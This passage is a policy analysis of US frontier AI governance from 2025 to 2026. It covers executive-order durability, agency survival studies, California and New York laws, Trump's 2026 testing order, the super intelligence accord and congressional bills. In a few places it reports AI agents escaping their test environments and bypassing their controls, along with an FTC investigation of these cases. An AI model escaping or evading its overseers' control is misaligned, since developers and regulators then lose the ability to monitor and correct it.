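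Trump signed 220 orders in his first term, so Biden revoked 19 percent of them in 100 days. Biden signed 162, so Trump revoked 56 percent in less than six weeks. That is several times the historical rate for a whole term. (Lawfare is wrong that Trump's list of 67 orders was the longest ever in a single order, since Reagan's was five times as long. But Reagan was clearing out dead orders, and Trump was reversing live policy.)

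An order on a subject that divides the parties is therefore much less secure now than the long-run figures suggest. The next president will also inherit far more orders. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 orders that Trump signed between his second inauguration and 22 October 2026, including the 2026 order on frontier models.

Some orders are hard to reverse because of what officials have already done under them. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents are less likely to revoke orders that, for example, transfer land or move property. Biden's reporting duty was easy to reverse because it produced nothing unless BIS kept asking for reports. Officials still had the answers to the January 2024 survey, but those described companies' plans at the time and soon went out of date.

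An order can also create supporters who later defend it. *Persistent unilateral action* uses a mathematical model of interest groups to argue that a sympathetic president can use executive action to strengthen a weak group and soften the opposition to it. AISI is a loose example, since two of the companies that had signed agreements with it later lobbied for its survival.

### Agencies created by statute and by executive action

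The best evidence on how legal form affects survival comes from agencies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the official *United States Government Manual* to study 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory bodies, research institutions, and offices too small to be listed in the manual. He counted an agency as ended if the government eliminated it completely, or if its name, location and functions all changed.

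By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, though those counts give 59 percent. Either figure contradicts the old idea that government agencies almost never end, which rested partly on Herbert Kaufman's 1976 finding that only 27 of 421 agencies had disappeared. Lewis argued that Kaufman's sample was biased towards durable agencies because it missed those created after 1923 and closed before 1973.

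Lewis's Cox model produced these results:

- Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Kaufman had found no difference.
- A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began raised the risk by about 67 percent.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress.
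- After a complete switch from one party's control of government to the other's, the risk rose by 236 percent. (Multiplying the coefficients together, which is how a Cox model combines them, gives an even larger increase, to almost five times the risk.)

A statute halves the risk and a hostile president raises it by two-thirds, so a statutory agency under a hostile president is still slightly safer than an executive agency under a friendly one. That advantage disappears if the hostile president's party also controls Congress.

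Lewis says statutory agencies last longer because a president cannot abolish them without Congress, and because the agencies can more easily build support on the committees that authorize and fund them.

### The chances after four and eight years

Lewis observed 251 agency endings in 6,477 agency-years, or 3.9 percent a year. This rate combines statutory and executive agencies, so estimating separate rates requires an assumption about how many of those years belonged to each. If each kind accounted for half, and a statutory agency had 0.48 times the risk of an executive one, the rates would be 2.5 percent a year for statutory agencies and 5.2 percent for executive ones.

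The table uses the 11 and 20 percent per-term revocation rates for executive orders and assumes they stay the same in a second term.

| | Still in force after four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Average executive order | 89% | 79% |
| Order like the 2023 order, under opposing presidents | 80% | 64% |
| Agency created by executive action | 81% | 65% |
| Agency created by statute | 90% | 82% |

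The gap between statutory and executive agencies does not depend much on the share of agency-years assumed for each. Whether statutory agencies made up a quarter or three-quarters of the agency-years, 78 to 84 percent of them would still exist after eight years, compared with 59 to 69 percent of executive agencies.

The average executive order lasts about as long as a statutory agency, but this comparison makes orders look more durable than they are. An order that no longer serves a purpose can remain in force for decades without staff or funding, while an agency needs both every year. The estimate in the second row is probably too optimistic as well, because Trump revoked more than half of Biden's orders almost immediately.

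AISI was too small for Lewis to count. Even if he had counted it, his rules would have treated it as surviving 2025, because it stayed inside NIST despite changes to its name and some of its work. His figures therefore don't measure changes like Lutnick's.

### Laws and programmes change too

Congress often cuts or repeals its own programmes. Christopher Berry and William Howell of the University of Chicago examined all 2,059 federal programmes set up between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that they found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, and that these rates rose when control of Congress changed parties. Eliminations spiked in 1981, Reagan's first year in office.

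A law can also survive but lose important parts. Scheffler (2024) describes several provisions of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, that Congress or the courts removed or scaled back, some before they took effect. He attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that helped the law pass also made it easier to undo.

Sponsors of the 2024 AI Safety Institute bills made a similar bargain. They kept the provisions voluntary and accepted sunset clauses, both of which would have made a law easier to let lapse.

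### Would the statutory agencies have lasted anyway?

Lewis's result does not prove that a statute makes an agency last longer. Laws are much harder to pass than orders are to sign, so agencies created by statute start with more support than those a president creates alone, and they might have lasted longer even without a statute.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 2 percent of popular agencies and 6 percent of controversial ones end each year, whatever their legal form. If three-quarters of statutory agencies are popular but only a quarter of executive ones are, 3 percent of statutory agencies and 5 percent of executive ones would end each year. Statutory agencies would then have 60 percent of the risk that executive ones have, even though legal form has no effect in this example. Lewis's estimate was about 50 percent.

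Lewis controlled for some differences between the two groups, including whether an agency was temporary and whether it had its own line in the budget, but he had no measure of how much support each agency had when it began. Some of the protection he found is surely real, but the studies cannot show how much.

The federal AI laws of 2020 to 2022 are also a weak test of how long statutes last, because they were uncontroversial. A statutory agency that a president wants to close is a better test.

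### Three statutory agencies since 2025

Trump's officials tried to close or greatly shrink three bodies that Congress had protected by law: the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which delivered foreign aid; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks and lenders; and the Department of Education. Courts ruled differently on staff, money and the removal of officials, and most of the Supreme Court's decisions were emergency orders that applied only while the lawsuits continued.

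President Kennedy created USAID by executive order in 1961, and Congress established it in statute in 1998. In early 2025 officials put most of its staff on leave, and by March they had cancelled 83 percent of its programmes. A federal judge in Maryland found on 18 March that the closure probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold ten days later. On 1 July the State Department took over the remaining aid programmes, although Congress had not voted to abolish the agency.

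Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that it would not need an appropriation every year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop work. In March a judge in Washington ordered the administration not to dismantle the bureau, and soon afterwards she blocked a plan to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees. An appeals panel ruled against her in August, but in December the full appeals court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case, which left her injunction in place.

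Vought's officials also argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings from which it could legally fund the bureau. The judge rejected that argument on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. But Congress had already cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half in a July 2025 reconciliation law that needed no Democratic votes.

**The Department of Education.** In March 2025 Trump ordered the education secretary to prepare to close the department as far as the law allowed. The administration accepted that only Congress could abolish the department, but cut its staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200. A judge ordered the administration to reinstate the dismissed employees. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 14 July, without giving reasons and with three justices dissenting. In November the department began moving programmes to other departments through agreements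 with them.

The CFPB kept most of its staff because a judge intervened before the mass layoffs took effect. At USAID, the government cancelled contracts before the courts could decide whether doing so was legal, and a later ruling could not easily have brought back the projects or the people. In these two cases, how quickly the courts acted mattered more than how strong the statutes were.

### Money and officials

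Courts protected money the government already owed more strongly than money it had yet to spend. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block an order that the government pay aid groups for work they had finished. In April and August it held that challenges to cancelled grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but generally cannot order an agency to restore a programme.

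Congress can also cancel funding it has already approved. In July 2025 it cancelled about $9 billion at Trump's request, most of it foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the Senate approve such requests by a simple majority, so Congress can cancel a statute's funding without the 60 Senate votes generally needed to repeal the statute.

Trump then asked Congress in late August to cancel another $4.9 billion. The Act lets a president hold money back for 45 days while Congress considers a request. The fiscal year would end before the 45 days did, so the funds would expire even if Congress did nothing. On 26 September the Supreme Court allowed him to withhold about $4 billion of it, saying that the Act probably prevented aid groups from suing. The Act mainly leaves enforcement to the head of GAO, whose office had filed only one such suit, in 1975.

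Statutory protection did not keep officials in their jobs either. By law, a president can remove Federal Trade Commission members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025 without claiming any of these. The Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while her case continued, as it had with members of labour and consumer-safety bodies. In December 2025 it heard arguments on whether to overrule the 1935 precedent that upheld such protections.

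The dispute over removals matters little for AI testing because neither of the 2024 bills gave the head of AISI a fixed term or protection from dismissal. The Commerce Secretary could have replaced that person at any time.

### What a statute adds in practice

A statute makes a policy slower and harder to undo. Trump ended the 2023 order's reporting duty by including the order in a list of those he revoked. His officials spent all of 2025 in litigation over the CFPB, which Congress created by statute, and still could not carry out their planned layoffs. If a statute delayed cuts to an office that tests new AI models by a year, several major models could be released in that time.

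A statute also gives some people grounds to sue. The CFPB's employees' union and consumer groups could argue that officials were dismantling something Congress had required, and nobody could make that argument for the developers' reports. But a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, and few people could show one from the dismantling of a voluntary AI testing office. Developers receive no grants from CAISI and have no right to have their models tested, and a court would probably find the danger to the public from an untested model too general. CAISI's staff would have the clearest injury, but judges have often sent federal employees to specialized boards instead of hearing their claims.

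Finally, a statutory duty stays in force even when the office responsible for it has no staff. The next education secretary can rebuild the department without asking Congress, and must still carry out the laws it administers. OMB's duty to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, which remained in force after the guidance was overdue, was a minor example. A statute would add less for CAISI, because a future Commerce Secretary could already rebuild it under NIST's general powers, but it would require the Secretary to do so.

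A statute does not supply money, staff or a president who wants the work done, and officials can still do the minimum or follow its wording while changing its purpose. If Congress had passed either of the 2024 bills, Lutnick could still have shifted CAISI's focus towards Chinese models, because both left officials largely free to choose what to test.

Congress can reduce these gaps by writing more specific laws. In November 2025, a clause in a stopgap spending law reversed the layoffs agencies had made during that autumn's government shutdown and barred new ones until 30 January 2026. Lewis suggested in 2002 that detailed statutory instructions, required procedures and budget rules might protect a policy better than the agency's structure does. For a testing office, that could mean a minimum number of evaluations each year, a report to Congress by a set date, and a ban on spending money to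 close the office.

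## July 2025 to December 2026: new orders, state laws and voluntary accords

From July 2025, Trump rebuilt federal policy on frontier AI in the forms that are easiest to undo: executive orders, a testing framework that officials did not make public, and a one-page accord with six companies. States passed statutes in the same period, and by December 2026 the main binding duties on frontier developers came from state law.

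### The action plan and the order against state laws

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline Trump had set in January. Most of it was about deregulation, data centres and exports, but the White House also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, alongside their developers and agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also wanted CAISI to check Chinese systems for security flaws. These recommendations came with no new money and no power over companies, and some took a long time to carry out. One was to add AI incidents to the government's procedures for responding to cyberattacks. NIST, the NSA and CISA acted on it in October 2026 by publishing ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents bypass their controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA,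 CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The White House had also suggested in the plan that agencies take a state's AI rules into account when awarding AI funding. Trump went much further on 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. (In its opening lines, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he credited Order 14179 with revoking Biden's policy, though an earlier order had done that.)

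Trump gave his officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Pam Bondi announced it on 9 January 2026, a day early.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that made AI models alter truthful answers or forced developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
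- Commerce also had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband programme's money, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when consumer-protection law already did so.
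- Two White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt, or displace, state AI laws. The administration sent Congress a framework for one in March 2026, but Congress did not pass it.

### Why an order cannot repeal a state law

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Federal law here means the Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order issued without such a power does not override state law.

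The Supreme Court applied this rule to a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican nationals on death row. The justices held that the memorandum could not override Texas's procedural law because no treaty or statute gave Bush that power.

Each of Trump's measures depends on some other authority. The task force has to persuade a judge, and it will likely argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. Conditions on grants face the same objection that defeated Trump's order on sanctuary cities, which is that Congress controls spending. The FCC's powers cover communications by wire and radio,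 and a court that no longer defers to agencies may well doubt that those powers extend to safety reports from AI developers.

Until a court or Congress acts, the state laws remain in force. A developer that stopped complying because of Trump's order could still face a state penalty.

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The task force's early litigation did not target the laws on frontier models.

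### What California and New York require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, shortly after Trump's order, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
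| Developers with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
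| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 10^26 threshold comes from Biden's 2023 order. California defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model can contribute by helping with weapons, by committing cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. SB 53 also protects employees who report such dangers.

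Neither state tests models itself or can hold back a release. The strongest provision is probably California's rule that a large developer must follow its own published framework. The developer decides what goes in the framework, but the state attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it.

These laws are open to the First Amendment argument in Trump's order because they work mainly by forcing companies to disclose information. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California law that made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech. California can reply that a company's procedures for protecting its model weights are facts about a product, whereas X had to take positions on controversial speech. California's argument is the better one, but a judge could still object to parts of the risk assessments, which involve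 a good deal of opinion.

### Why the White House came back to testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave access to a limited group of organizations, including makers of widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* links the 2026 order to the concerns that followed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) more cautiously calls the order "seemingly" a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

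Two things probably made Mythos more persuasive to this administration than earlier warnings. Its abilities were easy to demonstrate, which met the standard Lutnick set when he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". And a private company had decided by itself who would get a powerful hacking tool first. Trump's order addresses both, since it would give officials an early look at such models and a role in choosing who else gets them.

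CAISI had already been testing models under agreements from the Biden administration. The White House now wanted a regular process that included the intelligence agencies.

### The order Trump did not sign on 21 May

The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the order by Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that would slow the US in its competition with China.

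Trump did not sign an order that day, although some accounts say he did. Nor would the May draft have made government review mandatory, as others say. Lennett quotes the draft, under which developers "would be able to" give the government access to their models. Like the final order, the draft said it could not be read as authority for licences. The confusion probably arose because officials had earlier compared their plans to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

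Trump signed the order on 2 June. Lennett calls the two texts nearly identical but identifies one change, which cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The shorter period mattered to companies that release major models every few months, and it may have won over some of the critics.

### The 2026 order, clause by clause

Section 2, on defending computer systems, is mostly about preparing for attackers who use AI. Trump gave the Defense Department (which he calls the Department of War), the committee that oversees national security systems, and CISA 30 days to prioritise defending their networks. CISA also had to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get better tools. OMB had 30 days to look for grant money for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and the Office of Personnel Management had 60 days to expand a hiring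 programme for cybersecurity specialists.

Several companies may scan the same code and overwhelm its maintainers with reports of the same flaw, a problem that models like Mythos make worse. The Treasury's clearinghouse would coordinate the scanning, check that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Treasury is a surprising choice to lead it, since CISA already runs the government's main list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Trump gave CISA and the NSA consulting roles, and companies take part voluntarily.

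Section 3(a) gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They only have to consult NIST, and through it the Commerce Department, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. "Such a determination" could mean either the choice of threshold or the decision that a particular model has crossed it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) treats it as the decision on particular models. The NSA director probably controls both in practice.

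Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass it, and publishing it might show attackers what to work on. But secrecy also prevents a developer from checking whether its model is covered, whereas under Biden's threshold it could do so by counting operations. It has to ask the government or wait for an assessment that officials share "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) gave the same agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

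The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers access for only two days is still within the framework. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 November and to the public on 1 December, the government could have access from 2 October.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 can be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that it does not mention export controls, and that a covered model is "a strong candidate" for them. BIS tried to control the export of some model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, so a company that volunteers its model for classification could help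 build the case for restricting it.

Section 4 requires the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Trump relied on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, and created no new offence.

### Is the framework really voluntary?

Lennett quotes two critics of the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use open-ended orders like this one to gain more control over AI companies.

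Sanders is right about the text, because a developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule. Thierer has a point about the largest companies, which want government contracts and may need export licences. A small developer with no federal business has much less to lose by staying out, so the framework is probably weakest for the developers the government knows least about.

Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck thought Trump could not have made the tests compulsory. Quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, he called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He is right about forcing companies to hand over their models, since no existing statute gives an obvious basis for that. If he also meant information, he overstated the limit, because BIS had already required companies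 to provide it in its January 2024 survey.

### What officials delivered by the deadlines

The 30-day deadline fell on 2 July and the 60-day deadline on 1 August. Several of the 30-day tasks only required officials to "prioritize" something or to determine whether money was available, so officials could comply without producing anything public. The clearinghouse was more concrete, but it had no funding request of its own.

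In Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, a White House official says the framework was finished on schedule. The article casts doubt on how far officials had designed it "with AI developers", as Trump had instructed. People familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing in early August. They expected it to resemble the tests already under way.

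The White House was still keeping the framework secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The case for classifying the benchmark is much stronger than the case for hiding the terms on which companies can volunteer. A developer that was not at the briefing cannot know what protection its model would get or how long the government would keep it. Outsiders also cannot verify the White House's claim that officials met the deadline.

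### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None |
| Trigger | 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Who applies the trigger | The developer, by counting operations | The director of the NSA |
| Agency in charge | Commerce, through BIS | Treasury, the NSA and CISA together |
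| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority over agencies |
| When the government learns of a model | When the company plans to train it | When the developer chooses to share it |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's trigger is better targeted than Biden's because it depends on what a model can do. A model with Mythos-level hacking ability that was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could have fallen outside Biden's threshold but would meet Trump's, if its developer came forward.

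The 2026 order is much narrower, however. A model that gave real help in making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test that model, but only if the developer had signed an agreement with CAISI. The order also does not address models that escape human control, except for whatever the classified cyber tests detect.

The next president could revoke the 2026 order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. That president would have even less to undo, because the framework has no regulation behind it and companies send no reports under it.

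### "Super intelligence" and the accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. He told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). The order uses the term as a new name for AI, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems more capable than people. It imposes no duty on developers.

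Trump excluded statutory documents because he cannot change the words of an act of Congress, so the AI in Government Act still has its old name. CAISI was easier to rename because no statute mentions it by name. By October NIST was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in less than three years.

The same day, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company promised four layers of control:

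- controls that monitor models during training and use, covering risks such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models out of systems they should not enter
- an internal team to check that these controls work and fix them if they do not
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board to review compliance

Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign the one-page accord, which had no penalties or timetable. Trump called the accord both "morally binding" and "self-policing". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the ceremony to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

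Trump's June order set up a way for officials to examine a model before release, while the accord covers how companies control their models during training and afterwards, which the order barely touches. Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the order, towards lighter regulation, but an outside auditor could find problems inside a company that a 30-day government test would miss. However, the company hires the auditor, and the accord doesn't specify what happens if the auditor finds something wrong.

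The accord may have one legal route to enforcement, through the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and did not comply might face similar action. Signing the accord would probably not be enough on its own, since the promise was made to the president. The companies' safety frameworks under SB 53 have a firmer legal basis, because California law requires companies to follow them.

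### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social, his social network, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The three vice chairs are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

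Other members include Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sacks, who had opposed the May draft, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Stan reports that Ferguson had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organization METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Ferguson now has to coordinate with OpenAI and Anthropic as partners while his agency investigates them.

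The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day clock (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By that count, its report is due on 12 February 2027. The subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

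The charter leaves the main responsibility for managing risk with the industry. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Force is to recommend improvements to the government's response "under existing authorities". But the charter also raises the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a duty would probably need a new law, though BIS could have asked about some of these incidents under its 2024 proposal.

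For now the Force is relying on pressure. After an incident involving an Anthropic test model, its leaders warned companies that week that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. Michael is building a system for developers to report such problems, and Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are running a group on the accord. The Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the Force's members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

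Democrats in Congress criticized the arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy with authorization from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Stan describes the Force as having "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government".

The lack of authorization does not make the Force illegal, but it limits the Force's powers and staffing. Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, but the Force itself cannot demand a model or fine a company. Congress's spending laws also routinely bar agencies from pooling money for a council unless a statute specifically allows it, which makes it hard to give a body like this its own staff. Clayton can borrow people from other departments, but those departments can recall them.

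The charter allows Trump to extend the work past 120 days or move it to an existing agency. Moving it would give the work a stronger legal basis if the agency already had suitable powers.

### November and December 2026

The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November, under a memorandum dated 13 October. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil AI cases and is its main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force also took over the one that Bondi had set up to sue states, so the same unit now handles crimes committed with AI and legal challenges to state laws that regulate AI developers.

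Two days earlier, voters had given Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new majorities would investigate how closely AI companies had worked with Trump. Committee chairs can call Clayton to testify and request the unpublished framework, but making the voluntary arrangements binding would require a law.

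On 3 December the administration met the accord's signatories and set a timetable, which the accord had lacked. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" hold a first meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

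The White House did not say that it would publish the audits or explain what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. But the deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether OpenAI or Meta has hired an auditor. The Force's report is due six weeks later.

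## 2026: bills in Congress on frontier AI

The June order and the September accord both depend on companies' cooperation. In the same year, members of Congress wrote bills that would replace cooperation with legal duties, or at least give the government's testing body a law of its own. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the 2024 House bill on AISI, led the three most developed texts:

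- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put CAISI into law as a voluntary testing body.
- The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* was a discussion draft that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined a law for CAISI with duties on developers and limits on state laws.
- The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the two introduced in July as H.R. 9925, kept the duties and added a power to halt a model.

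A House committee approved the CAISI bill in June. None of the three bills appears to have reached a vote in the full House or Senate by early December.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | CAISI at NIST, under a new name | CAISI in the Commerce Department | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Duties on developers | None | Safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports within 15 days | Safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours |
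| Power to compel | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The same fines, and orders to suspend or restrict a model |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | No sum; registration fees |
| End date | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment, for CAISI | None |
| State laws | Mostly unaffected | Three years of preemption | Preemption in three areas, with no time limit |

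### A law for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. The acronym would still be CAISI, but "Security" would replace "Standards" in the name.

The 2024 House bill allowed its centre to evaluate AI systems but did not require it to. The new bill would require the director to evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from adversary countries such as China. The director would also have to offer developers voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests, including tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The bill does not mention loss of control, though a director could treat it as a national security risk. CAISI would have 180 days to publish a definition of "covered frontier system" based on what a system can do.

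A developer could still refuse to take part. CAISI would gain no power to make or enforce rules, and in most cases it could test an unwilling company's model only after release.

The bill would strengthen CAISI's position. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Trump's June order did not mention CAISI. Under this clause, he could hardly have left the director out of the drafting, though he could still have ignored the director's advice.

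The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

Like the 2024 House bill, the bill also bans using information from a company to regulate that company, with no exception for emergencies. The director may publish evaluations, but may publish information that a company has supplied only with the company's consent. A developer could therefore probably keep pre-release test results out of public view.

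The bill authorizes funds for six fiscal years but closes CAISI after five calendar years. If it became law in January 2027, CAISI would close in January 2032, about a third of the way through the last fiscal year with authorized funding.

### The committee vote

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the argument was about money. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, and the bill would at most double that. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 experts.

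He said nobody could yet know the right amounts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Neither man defended $20 million as enough, which suggests they were worried about losing votes on the House floor. When Biden signed the 2023 order, renting the chips for one training run of 10^26 operations would have cost about seven times that.

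Even so, this is the frontier AI bill most likely to become law. It imposes no duties on companies, and Trump's science adviser has told Obernolte's committee that a law for CAISI is an important part of the administration's agenda.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act was much broader than the CAISI bill. Its subjects included workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity, international standards and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

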